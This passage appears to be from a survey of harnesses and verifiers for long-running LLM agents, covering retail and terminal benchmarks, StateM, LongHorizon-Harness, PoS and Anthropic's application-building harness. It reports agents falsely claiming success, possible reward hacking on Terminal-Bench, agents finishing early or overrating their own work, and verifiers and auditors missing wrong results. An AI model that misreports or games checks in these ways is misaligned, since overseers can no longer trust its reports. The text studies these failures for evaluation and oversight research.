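| Correct | 16 (17%) | 76 | 92 |

Six of the 54 wrong results that the verifier did not reject came from conversations that hadn't ended normally, so the harness would not have accepted them. That leaves 48 false passes in 229 runs, or 20.96%. Without the verifier, the same runs would have produced 131 false passes, or 57.21%.

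An operator who relies on the accepted results needs to know how many of them are correct. Assume that without the verifier the harness accepts every run that ends normally. All 92 correct runs did, so the share is

92 / (92 + 131) ≈ 41% without the verifier

76 / (76 + 48) ≈ 61% with it

The check made accepted work more reliable, but almost four in ten accepted results were still wrong.

Some of the rejected failures were probably easy to spot. The study treats any normal end to a conversation as a claim of completion, even if the agent admitted it couldn't do the task. A verifier that reads the dialogue can reject an admitted failure without checking anything. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, classified 895 failed retail runs by newer models. The agents claimed success in 47% of them and admitted failure in 28%, and the rest were ambiguous.

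False claims of success are much harder to detect. Advani tested whether five models could distinguish them from real successes, and the best scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models treated confident closing language as evidence that the work was done, and giving them the full task specification didn't help.

In Zhang, Xu and Chen's experiment, the verifier also did worst with the most successful models. Their rates for each model imply that it rejected only 8 of 34 wrong results from the two DeepSeek models, which succeeded in 62% of these runs, but 75 of 103 from the other four. Each model judged its own work, so the DeepSeek models may have been more lenient judges, or their mistakes may have been harder to spot.

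When agents succeed more often, a verifier also has more correct results to reject by mistake. The newer models in Advani's data succeeded in 3,134 of 4,029 retail runs, or 78%. If the verifier rejected 61% of their wrong results and 17% of their correct ones, as it did overall, it would withhold about 135 of each in 1,000 runs.

The verifier raised more false alarms in a small pilot on six airline tasks. It again rejected 61% of wrong results (25 of 41), but it also rejected 41% of correct ones (7 of 17). With so few correct results, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 18% to 67%. The airline scorer may also be wrong, since Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original version reports known problems in 24 of its 50 tasks.

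### Putting a price on success and error

Whether a plan or a verifier is worth more depends on the cost of a false pass. Zhang, Xu and Chen calculate the net value of each configuration relative to a bare agent, which has no added components:

NV = VΔP + LΔF − ΔC

V is the value of a correct result and ΔP the change in the success rate. L is the loss from each false pass and ΔF the reduction in the false-pass rate. ΔC is the added cost of model calls per run. Setting the net value to zero gives the break-even loss:

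L* = (ΔC − VΔP) / ΔF

The table gives these figures for tasks that involve actions such as cancellations, returns and exchanges. The full stack combines the plan and the verifier with memory, rules for using tools, and an evaluator that can trigger repairs. The net values are averages over three cases, in which a correct result is worth $1, $5 or $20.

| Configuration | ΔP | ΔF | ΔC | Net value if L = $2 | Net value if L = $200 |
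|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | +0.1897 | 0.1675 | $0.0041 | $1.97 | $35.13 |
| Verifier only | +0.0655 | 0.4838 | $0.0079 | $1.53 | $97.31 |
| Full stack | −0.0411 | 0.4982 | $0.0947 | $0.55 | $99.20 |

If a correct result is worth $5, the full stack's break-even loss is

L* = (0.0947 + 5 × 0.0411) / 0.4982 ≈ $0.60

The full stack is therefore better than the bare agent if a false pass costs more than about 60 cents. The verifier alone prevents almost as many false passes at a twelfth of the added cost, so the rest of the stack is hard to justify on these figures.

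The verifier can't have caused its apparent gain in success, but the ranking stays the same if that gain is set to zero. The plan's gain of 19 points is larger than the earlier 7 because this comparison is with no added text and uses a different set of models and tasks. The calculation also weights each model equally, even if it has few runs.

The formula has a gap that favours verifiers. It counts a correct result as a success even if the verifier rejects it, so withholding good work costs nothing. Suppose instead that a rejected correct result is worth nothing. Over the 229 retail runs, the verifier then saves 83 false passes and loses 16 correct results. Ignoring the small cost of model calls, it pays only if

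83L > 16V, or L > 0.19V

If a correct result is worth $5, the final check is now worthwhile only when a false pass costs more than about 96 cents. If agents succeed 78% of the time and the rejection rates stay the same, a false pass must cost about as much as a correct result is worth. The formula also leaves out the cost of writing plans and reviewing rejected work.

### Why the full stack cost the most

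The full stack cost an average of $0.074 per run, compared with $0.014 for the bare agent. It succeeded in 35.9% of runs, compared with 37.9% for the bare agent and 48.1% for the agent with only the plan.

Most of its components make extra model calls or lengthen the context. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average run grew from about 73,000 tokens to 251,000. Memory used 20% of the larger total, evaluation 11%, and the final verifier 0.2%. The agent's ordinary work also doubled, to about 153,000 tokens.

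The study can't show which component kept the success rate down, but the evaluator may have contributed. Adding only the evaluator and its repair loop to the bare agent almost doubled the cost and slightly lowered the success rate, to 36.2%.

The published rates imply that 27 of 142 full-stack runs also never reached a normal end, compared with 9 of 235 for the bare agent. All 27 results were wrong. An unfinished run can't be a false pass, so the stack's false-pass rate of 18.3% looks better than it should. The stack's verifier rejected only 38 of 91 wrong results.

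The comparison is uncertain because the full stack has fewer runs than the other configurations, which have 229 to 237 each, and the missing runs are not a random selection. For example, GLM-4-Air has 6 runs with the full stack and 48 with the bare agent.

Matching runs by model and task removes some of this imbalance, but then Claude Haiku's seven full-stack runs count as much as 47 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those seven runs cost $0.49 each on average and probably account for most of the stack's added cost in the table. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are clearer because its data are nearly complete. Its success rate fell from 60% with the bare agent to 38% with the full stack.

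### A check that comes after the refund

The agent has already changed the database by the time the verifier reads the conversation. Under the retail policy, cancelling an order paid for with a gift card triggers an immediate refund. Once the agent has changed the items in a pending order, it can't change them again or cancel the order. If the verifier then rejects the result, the refund stands and the agent may be unable to try again.

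Actions that change data account for much of the risk, although Cuadron and colleagues found that they make up only 14–18% of steps. In airline tasks, each extra or missing action of this kind cut Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing step that only read data. This is the main argument for gates that act before each step, like those in the task-state experiments.

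Access to the database would only partly improve a final check. Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the stored state when the stakes are high. A program could confirm that a promised refund exists, but confirming that the customer was entitled to it or had asked for it would be harder. The benchmark's scorer can check these things because it has an answer key, which a real shop doesn't have.

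Being able to request a repair would help when the agent omits a step, such as updating an address, but not after an exchange that the policy allows only once. More checking can also use many tokens and slow the task. In *Prefix Executability*, a GPT-5.4 verifier with a budget of five validations added about 41,000 tokens and 177 seconds without measurably improving the reliability of the agent's steps.

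Zhang, Xu and Chen did not follow the rejected cases any further. In a real shop, someone would have to decide whether to release, repair or reverse each one. The verifier's rejections could help that person find errors, since 83 of the 99 retail results it rejected were wrong. But a reviewer who checked only those cases would miss the 48 wrong results that the verifier passed.

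## Long terminal tasks with exit conditions and audited progress

Zhang, Xu and Chen's final verifier ran too late to repair anything. Two harnesses from August 2026 check long command-line tasks while the agent can still fix its mistakes. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into phases and makes the agent meet written conditions before it leaves each one. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into rounds and has a separate agent inspect the result of each one.

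Both teams used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks such as compiling software, setting up a server or recovering a database. Hidden tests determine the score. According to Vals AI, an evaluation company that has run Terminal-Bench, a model must pass every test for a task to get any credit, so it fails the task if it overlooks a single requirement.

### How StateM moves an agent between states

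StateM's plan is a *runbook*, a text file that both the agent and the operator can read and edit:

B = (S, s₀, S_T, E, Φ)

S is the set of states, s₀ is the starting state, S_T is the set of states in which the task may end, and E is the set of permitted transitions. Φ maps each state to its instructions and exit conditions.

Each state in StateM covers a whole phase of work. The sample runbook for coding has states for starting, planning, executing, reviewing and handing over, plus one for clearing an overlong context, and a review can lead back to execution. The agent chooses its own actions within a state, so StateM controls them in much less detail than Oota and colleagues' hierarchical executor does.

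To move on, the agent enters the command "goto" with the name of the next state. The harness then works through six steps:

1. It confirms that the runbook permits this transition.
2. It evaluates the exit conditions of the current state.
3. It runs any saving operations, such as writing progress to a file.
4. It evaluates any conditions attached to this particular transition.
5. If everything has succeeded, it records the new state.
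6. It gives the agent the new state's instructions.

If a required check fails, the agent stays where it is and can see which condition it missed.

The exit conditions vary in strength. The harness can run a command or inspect a file itself, ask a person to approve, or have another model call review the work. It can also give the agent a checklist to confirm, but this records only the agent's own claims. The sample runbook relies heavily on checklists. An agent leaves the execution state by confirming, among other things, that it ran the tests. The only condition the harness checks automatically is that a progress file exists and isn't empty.

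A task to set up a Git server that publishes files to a website used a stronger gate. Before leaving the verification state, the agent had to copy the repository, commit a change, push it and fetch the resulting web page. GPT-5.5 failed all five attempts without StateM and succeeded in all five with it. Qin and colleagues point out that the model could already configure every component, but the gate made it test them together.

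StateM keeps the current state, the history of transitions and the results of checks outside the model's context. If the process crashes during a review, the restarted agent queries this record to learn that it is in the review state and which checks remain. The harness can't restore work that the agent never saved or undo a change to an outside system. Operations that run at a transition should therefore be safe to repeat.

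StateM can also intercept an agent that tries to stop early. The harness sends the unmet conditions back to the agent unless the task has reached a final state or is waiting for something external. One development run lasted 22 hours, and its record remained available as the harness refreshed or shortened the context.

### One round of LongHorizon-Harness

LongHorizon-Harness has three roles: a manager, an executor and an auditor. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must compile the database program SQLite with gcov, a tool that records which lines of a program run, and make the result available in the command shell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did part of the work on its own but failed the task.

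The *manager* reads the task and the task state but has no access to the computer. It writes a contract for one subtask, stating the goal, acceptance criteria, limits and relevant findings from earlier rounds. For SQLite, the criteria covered the origin of the source code, the build location, the gcov instrumentation and whether the program would run. They also required the original source archive to remain intact and the program to be on the shell's PATH, the list of folders the shell searches for commands.

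Writing these criteria down makes a loose requirement testable. The PATH criterion requires the program to start when someone types only its name, whereas "available in the shell" could seem satisfied once the program runs from its own folder. The manager derives such criteria from the task description, without seeing the benchmark's tests.

The *executor* has up to 30 minutes to carry out the contract. It starts in a fresh context and receives the task, the current task state and any audit reports that the contract cites. Only the executor may change the environment. When it finishes, the harness passes on its short report and discards the rest of its trajectory.

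The *auditor* also starts with a fresh context and inspects the result with read-only tools for up to five minutes. It may use the executor's report to find files, but it has to check them directly. In the SQLite case, it examined the program, the PATH entry, the gcov symbols and the coverage files. The auditor reports whether the subtask is complete and whether the evidence is clean. If the harness detects that the auditor changed the workspace, the auditor's report can't support a "completed" entry.

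The manager then updates the task state, which lists requirements, artifacts and facts, each marked completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. Only clean audit evidence can justify marking an item completed, but the manager decides how to record the findings. It then issues another contract, ends the task, declares it blocked or asks the user for information. A task can run for up to 25 rounds.

The task state and audit reports are the only memory carried between rounds. In a network-analysis task, the plain agent returned to an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. LongHorizon-Harness recorded which evidence was still missing, and later executors collected it. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

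### Scores and costs

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. WeaveBench combines desktop and command-line work, while OSWorld 2.0 consists of long desktop workflows.

| Harness | Model | Benchmark | Baseline | With harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateM | GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.1% | 92.1% |
| StateM | GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.9% | 95.3% |
| StateM | GPT-5.6 Luna | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.7% | 85.4% |
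| StateM, runbook from GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| StateM, adapted runbook | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7% | 88.1% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | 20.6% | 35.3% |

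On Terminal-Bench, Qin and colleagues ran each task five times and Ma and colleagues ran each three times. Their scores aren't directly comparable, because Ma and colleagues allowed five hours per run while StateM's runs used the standard time limits.

StateM's 95.3% represents 424 successes in 445 runs, at a model cost of $1,062.95. Reviewers flagged nine of the successes for possible reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, written for version 2.0, gives such runs a score of zero. Qin and colleagues agree that four shouldn't count, which lowers the result to 94.4%. Counting all nine as failures would lower it to 93.3%, still more than eight points above the baseline. In late August, the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard did not yet list the result, and its top score was 83.8%.

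Qin and colleagues took their GPT baselines from published results and did not match the version of Codex, the OpenAI coding agent that StateM runs on, so updates to Codex could account for some of the gain. Ma and colleagues ran their own baselines on Terminal-Bench and WeaveBench, using the same model and coding agent as LongHorizon-Harness. Their OSWorld comparison is weaker because the baseline could use only the screen, while LongHorizon-Harness could also use the command line.

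The "$15 run" in the full title of *StateM* is a separate experiment with the cheaper DeepSeek model. The final evaluation cost $15.20 and adapting the runbook cost another $37.02. The score was 88.1%, or 88.8% if one task gets a longer time limit. The higher figure matches OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting.

Qin and colleagues contrast the $15.20 cost with a GPT-5.6 Sol submission that cost $574.68 but scored only 83.4%. DeepSeek scored nearly the same without StateM, at 82.7%, so most of the saving probably comes from the cheaper model. StateM added a further 5.4 points.

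### A belief about the present and a memory of the past

LongHorizon-Harness stores what its auditors have confirmed. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) argue that an agent also needs an explicit estimate of the current state. A memory might contain "opened the microwave" and, several steps later, "closed the microwave", so the agent has to work out which still holds. A belief about the present has one current entry, "the microwave is closed".

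In probability theory, a belief state is

bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ)

This is the probability that the world is in state s at time t, given the history h of actions and observations. The Battleship program approximated it with 500 possible boards. Luo and colleagues' system, PoS, has a language model write a structured description instead:

Bₜ = (Wₜ, G, Δₜᴱ, Δₜᴬ)

W describes the relevant objects, their condition and their relationships, with a confidence for each condition and relationship. G is the goal. The two Δ terms list what the agent still has to find out and what it still has to change.

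After every action, the agent updates this description and a model-based checker looks for contradictions within it or with the evidence. PoS also detects when the agent keeps acting without getting anywhere:

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of open requirements that stayed open throughout the last eight steps, S is the share of those steps without progress, and R measures how often the same situation recurred. PoS intervenes when H falls to 0.25 or below. The harness then adds an instruction suited to the problem, such as avoiding a repeated action or looking for evidence that separates two explanations. For example, if every requirement stayed open and six of the eight steps made no progress, H is at most 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so PoS intervenes.

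Luo and colleagues adapted the official LongHorizon-Harness code to four benchmarks, ALFWorld, LOCA-Bench, RCA-100 and ClinDiag, and compared it with PoS and an ordinary ReAct agent that sees its full history. LOCA-Bench has office tasks with software tools. In RCA-100 the agent finds the cause of server failures, and in ClinDiag it diagnoses patients.

| Benchmark | Model | Full history | LongHorizon-Harness | PoS |
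|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7% | 72.4% | 88.8% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-5.3 | 93.3% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| LOCA-Bench | Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| LOCA-Bench | GLM-5.3 | 62.9% | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| RCA-100 | Qwen3.7-Plus | 24.3% | 26.2% | 38.8% |
| RCA-100 | GLM-5.3 | 32.0% | 31.1% | 49.5% |
| ClinDiag | Qwen3.7-Plus | 38.9% | 40.6% | 45.0% |
| ClinDiag | GLM-5.3 | 46.9% | 45.5% | 52.2% |

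Across these models and a third, Kimi-K3, LongHorizon-Harness beat the full history in 9 of 12 comparisons. Its average gain was 5.6 points with Qwen, 3.2 with Kimi and 0.4 with GLM. PoS had the highest score in all 12.

LongHorizon-Harness performed worst on diagnosis. Luo and colleagues explain that an auditor can verify a file or a setting, but progress in diagnosis often means making one explanation more likely than another. PoS can store that change as a confidence, even when there is no finished result to verify.

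The comparison favours PoS in one respect, because the auditor's queries to the environment in LongHorizon-Harness counted towards the same limit as the executor's actions. In ClinDiag, which allows 30 tool calls, checking therefore left fewer calls for investigating the patient's case. PoS also used about five times as many tokens as the ordinary agent on RCA-100 with Qwen, and Luo and colleagues did not give the ordinary agent an equal amount of computation.

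### State, checking and extra computation

Neither Qin and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues removed individual components, so their results can't show how much the stored state and the checks each contributed. Luo and colleagues did remove components from PoS, and on LOCA-Bench its explicit record was of little use without the consistency checker. With the checker removed, PoS scored about the same as the ordinary agent with Qwen (44.6% against 43.6%) and GLM (62.7% against 62.9%), and slightly lower with Kimi.

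On diagnosis, however, PoS without the checker still scored 47.6% on RCA-100 with GLM, compared with 32.0% for the full history. Most of that gain must come from the belief record and the recovery instructions. Removing the recovery instructions instead of the checker cut the score to 42.7%, so the record seems to matter in its own right.

*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) gives a better idea of what checking can do by itself. It adds four checks to Terminus-2, a simple terminal harness. The checks run only when the agent says it has finished, and each can send the agent back to work once. The table shows DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results over four runs per task, with each row keeping the checks from the rows above it.

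| Added check | Average success, development benchmark | Average success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks solved in all four runs, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 72.2% | 58.4% |
| Harness runs a test command that the agent supplies | 57.8% | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| Agent must have run any command the task specifies | 56.8% | 77.8% | 66.3% |
| Harness runs the test command when the agent confirms completion | 57.5% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
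| Agent must support a reading by a second method | 64.0% | 75.3% | 65.2% |

These checks raised the Terminal-Bench score by 3 to 7 points without a runbook or an audited task state. That is close to StateM's gain with the same DeepSeek model and LongHorizon-Harness's gain with Qwen. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but both August studies lack an obvious control, a plain completion check.

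The effect of any one check is uncertain. The last check raised the development score by 6.5 points but lowered the Terminal-Bench score by 4.2. Wang and colleagues also reran some timed-out Terminal-Bench attempts for the three intermediate versions, which may have inflated those versions' scores.

Greater token use can't explain LongHorizon-Harness's improvement on Terminal-Bench, where it used 24% fewer tokens than plain Claude Code. The auditor used 38% of those tokens and the manager 8%. The harness may have saved tokens because each executor starts with a short context and doesn't process the whole history at every step. On WeaveBench, the harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as the baseline, and on OSWorld it used 3.6 times as many output tokens, so some of the gain on those benchmarks could come from extra attempts.

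The harness's effect on token use also depends on the model. On 17 game tasks from WeaveBench, LongHorizon-Harness cut Claude Opus 4.7's token use by a third and tripled Qwen's, while raising both models' average scores. Ma and colleagues suggest that the stronger model needs fewer rounds of repair.

Time limits can matter as much as tokens. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that, with the same OpenAI model, switching from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. A harness can therefore appear to make an agent more capable when it mainly helps the agent finish in time.

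### Tuning on the benchmark

Qin and colleagues developed StateM's runbook on Terminal-Bench 2.1 itself. Their rules barred the use of hidden tests, published solutions and task names, but they still used benchmark scores to guide changes to the runbook. They then froze it before testing GPT-5.6, which shows that the runbook works with a newer model, though not on new tasks.

This let conventions from the scoring programs enter the runbook. In some DNA-editing tasks, more than one insertion point is valid, but the scoring program expects the leftmost. This preference isn't in the task description, but it can end up in the runbook through repeated feedback. Qin and colleagues disclose the problem and describe a similar one with the precision required in video tasks.

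Their test on BusinessBench, a set of office and software tasks, gives a better idea of how the method transfers. They wrote a runbook for each of six task families using development examples, then froze it. The average across families rose by 5.6 points on the development examples and by 0.55 points on new ones.

Two families gained an average of 10.04 points on the new examples. The other four must therefore have lost about four points on average:

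(6 × 0.55 − 2 × 10.04) / 4 ≈ −4.2

Each example had only one run per condition, so some of this variation is chance. Qin and colleagues attribute the losses to runbooks that controlled the wrong part of the work. In code restructuring, for instance, the runbook emphasised compatibility with old code but didn't ensure that the agent completed every requested change.

Runbooks can also be specific to a model. The one developed with GPT-5.5 slightly lowered DeepSeek's score until Qin and colleagues adapted it. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they swapped harnesses between models. GPT-6-sol scored 78.7% on Terminal-Bench with plain Terminus-2, 81.7% with the harness developed for GPT-6-sol, and 75.8% with the one developed for DeepSeek.

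LongHorizon-Harness has stronger evidence of transfer because Luo and colleagues tested it independently on new benchmarks. Its gains there were mostly smaller than in the original study.

### Whether the auditor shares the executor's mistakes

Ma and colleagues used the same model as manager, executor and auditor in their main experiments. Fresh contexts prevent the auditor from inheriting the executor's reasoning, but all three roles may misread a task in the same way. If the manager writes the wrong acceptance test, the executor can satisfy it and the auditor can correctly report that the test passed.

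Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a misread contract can produce a "confidently verified wrong answer". Their results on Terminal-Bench are consistent with this. Success rose from 59% to 89% in system administration, where an auditor can inspect installed programs and running services. It fell from 79% to 67% in data science and from 92% to 75% in mathematics. Some tasks depend on hidden thresholds or scoring conventions that an auditor can't find by inspecting files. However, the data science and mathematics categories contain only eight and four tasks, so chance could also explain the declines.

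The auditor did catch errors that didn't depend on how it read the task. In one case, the executor saved a screenshot of the wrong view under the correct file name. The auditor rejected it, and the next executor captured the right one. The harness can assign different models to different roles. Repeating the experiment with an auditor model from another developer would show how many errors go undetected because the executor and auditor share a model, but Ma and colleagues report no such test.

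The audit reports give a later human reviewer better evidence than the executor's own account does. But they mainly describe the result, and the harness discards the trajectory that led to it. If an executor met every criterion but also made a harmful change that the contract didn't cover, the reports might not show it.

### Consistency across repeated runs

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent can repeat its success. GPT-5.6 Sol with StateM solved every Terminal-Bench task at least once in five runs, but failed 21 runs. Before removing any flagged runs, it solved between 68 and 83 of the 89 tasks (76% to 93%) all five times, depending on whether the failures fell on 21 different tasks or on as few tasks as possible.

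Wang and colleagues measured consistency by counting the tasks that a model solved in all four runs. With the final version of their harness, DeepSeek's count rose from 52 to 58 of the 89 tasks. GPT-6-sol's rose only from 61 to 62, although its average success rose by three points.

Ma and colleagues report averages over three runs on Terminal-Bench, but not how many tasks succeeded in all three. Treating all 267 runs per condition as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 15 points for their 7.5-point gain. Their OSWorld result with Claude Opus 4.7 is less certain. LongHorizon-Harness completed eight tasks that the baseline did not, but failed three that the baseline completed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

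## Anthropic's harness for building applications over several hours

Anthropic's engineers took on requests such as building a complete application from one sentence, which come without the hidden tests that Qin, Ma and their colleagues could use to score their harnesses. The engineers revised their harness as stronger Claude models arrived, and their published accounts explain which components they removed, which they kept and why. The accounts cover only a few applications, none is a controlled trial, and the people who built the harness also judged the results.

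### Progress stored in files

A large application takes more work than fits in one context, so the agent has to build it over several sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts on a software project, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Seven Mental's summary of that post, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, reports that agents typically failed by trying to build everything at once and using up their context on a half-finished program, or by declaring the project done too early. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), Prabaker and Wilson of Anthropic add that agents accepted features that only looked complete, such as a button with no working code behind it.

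The 2025 harness divided the work between an *initializer* agent and a coding agent. The initializer ran once. It split the product specification into a list of more than 200 features, and created a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the code. Each coding session then followed the same procedure:

1. Read the progress file.
2. Run the start-up script and a quick test to confirm that the application still works.
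3. Choose one feature that the list marks as not passing.
4. Build it and try it out in a browser that the agent controls.
5. If it works, save the code and mark the feature as passing.
6. If features remain, hand over to a new session with an empty context.

Prabaker and Wilson's write-up gives a sample entry for a chat application. To pass, the agent must open a channel, send a message, see it appear, reload the page and see it again. The reload would expose a message box that displays text without storing it.

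The feature list is a weaker form of task state than in Zhang, Kweon and Han's experiments, where a step counted as done only with a receipt. Here the coding agent tested its own feature and updated the feature's status. The team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the models overwrote it less often than ordinary formatted text. But the format doesn't prevent an agent from deleting a feature from the list when it can't build it.

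### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) reports two problems that remained on harder tasks. Agents lost coherence as their context filled, and some began to finish early as they approached what appeared to be its limit, a behaviour that Anthropic's engineers call "context anxiety". Agents also praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre.

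The harness had two ways to deal with a full context. *Compaction* summarises the earlier conversation so that the same session can continue. A *context reset* starts a new agent with an empty context and a handover file. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compaction alone wasn't enough to stop the agent from finishing early, so the 2025 harness relied on resets.

Rajasekaran separated building from judging because agents assessed their own work too leniently. The new harness has three agents: a planner, a generator that builds the application and an evaluator that tests it.

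The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran instructs it to be ambitious about features but to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake at this stage would affect everything built on it. Wilson reports that the initializer had listed hundreds of features, which forced later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

The specification is too general to serve as a test, so the generator and evaluator agree on a *sprint contract* before each sprint, which is a block of work on one feature. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal and can object to weak tests or missing cases. They exchange files until they agree, before the generator writes any code. The contract for one level editor had 27 criteria.

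When the generator finishes a sprint, the evaluator opens the running application with Playwright, a program that controls a web browser. The evaluator clicks through the interface as a user would, checks the server and database, and then grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults to repair.

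In LongHorizon-Harness, the manager writes the acceptance criteria alone. In Anthropic's harness, a sprint contract lets a second agent challenge the criteria before work begins. Both agents are copies of the same model, so they could still misread the task in the same way.

### Making design gradable

Rajasekaran first tried the split between generator and evaluator on the design of web pages, where no test can give a yes-or-no answer. Models don't answer "is this beautiful?" consistently, so Rajasekaran replaced the question with four criteria:

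- Design quality: do the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood?
- Originality: did the designer make deliberate choices, or use templates and standard components?
- Craft: are the spacing, contrast and hierarchy of type technically sound?
- Functionality: can users find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing?

Both agents received the criteria, which gave more weight to design quality and originality than to craft and functionality because Claude already did well on the last two. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator sample designs with detailed scores, so that its grades would match Rajasekaran's preferences.

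The evaluator explored each page in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or started again with a different one. A run lasted 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. In one run, for a fictional Dutch art museum's website, the ninth round produced a polished but conventional dark page. In the tenth, the generator discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery where visitors move between rooms through doorways.

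Scores generally rose before levelling off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A rising score shows that the generator is getting better at satisfying the evaluator, not necessarily that its designs are improving. The first version, made before the evaluator had given any feedback, was already clearly better than one made without the criteria, so some of the benefit came from putting the criteria in the generator's prompt. Describing the best designs as "museum quality" in the criteria also made the results look more alike.

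The evaluator was still too lenient after the roles were separated. In early runs, it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements that a person would dispute and rewrote its prompt, until its grades were reasonable. The case for a separate evaluator is that this tuning was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

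Zhang, Xu and Chen's verifier read only the end of a conversation and passed many wrong results. Rajasekaran's evaluator had access to the running application, as well as agreed criteria and a prompt tuned for scepticism. Rajasekaran did not test these advantages one at a time, so using a separate evaluator may matter less than giving it access to the application.

### One agent against the full harness

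For the main comparison, Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The request was for a two-dimensional retro game maker with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images used for characters and objects) and a playable test mode.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
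| Playing a game | Characters appeared but did not respond to the keys | The player could move a character and play |
| Other defects | Wasted screen space, no guidance on creating sprites before levels | The same lack of guidance, a character that overlapped a platform, a wall too high to jump |

The planner had turned the request into ten sprints covering 16 features, including sound, animation and an AI assistant for designing levels, so the harness also attempted much more than the single agent did.

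The evaluator described faults specifically enough to act on. It found that a tool for filling rectangles placed tiles only at the two ends of a drag. The delete key failed because the code required two selections when a click made only one. The server tried to read the word "reorder" in a web address as a number and returned an error. Prabaker says that the server code had passed its unit tests, which check parts of a program in isolation, despite this last fault. Only someone using the whole application would have noticed the fault.

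The harness cost 22 times as much as the single agent and took 18 times as long. Rajasekaran reports one run of each, and knew which was which when grading them. The single agent stopped after 20 minutes with the application's central feature broken, and nobody sent it back to fix the fault. For the $200 spent on the harness run, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent about 22 times or paid for many rounds of repair.

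The full harness built a working game maker and one short attempt did not, but this comparison can't show that the task needed three roles. In Wang and colleagues' terminal experiments, simple checks that sent the agent back to work had already produced a noticeable gain.

### What the engineers removed and kept

Rajasekaran argues that every component of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". These assumptions may be wrong from the start or become outdated as models improve. Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the harness by removing many parts at once, but could not match the original results or tell which parts had mattered. The next attempt was to remove one component at a time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work.

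| | 2025 harness, Sonnet 4.5 | Application harness, Opus 4.5 | Simplified harness, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Reset between sessions | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
| Order of work | One feature per session | One feature per sprint | One continuous build |
| Specification | Supplied by the user | Written by the planner | Written by the planner |
| Judging | Coding agent tests its own work | Evaluator after each sprint | Evaluator after each full build |
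| Shared records | Files | Files | Files |

Rajasekaran dropped the resets because Opus 4.5 mostly no longer finished early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) gives the same account and calls the resets "dead weight". In the talk, however, Prabaker says that Opus 4.5 had context anxiety and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Neither account reports how often either model stopped early, so readers can't tell which is right.

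Anthropic removed the sprints because Opus 4.6 could build coherently for more than two hours without them. It kept the planner because the generator, when given only the short request, started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

The evaluator's value depended on the task. Opus 4.6 could handle many builds reliably that had been at the limit of Opus 4.5's ability, and on those the evaluator only added cost. On harder builds it still found important gaps. Rajasekaran's example is a music production program that runs in a browser:

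| Phase | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hr 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hr 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hr 50 min | $124.70 |

The first evaluation found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. The second found that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound. The three evaluations made up only 8% of the cost, but the two builds that followed the evaluator's feedback made up another 34%.

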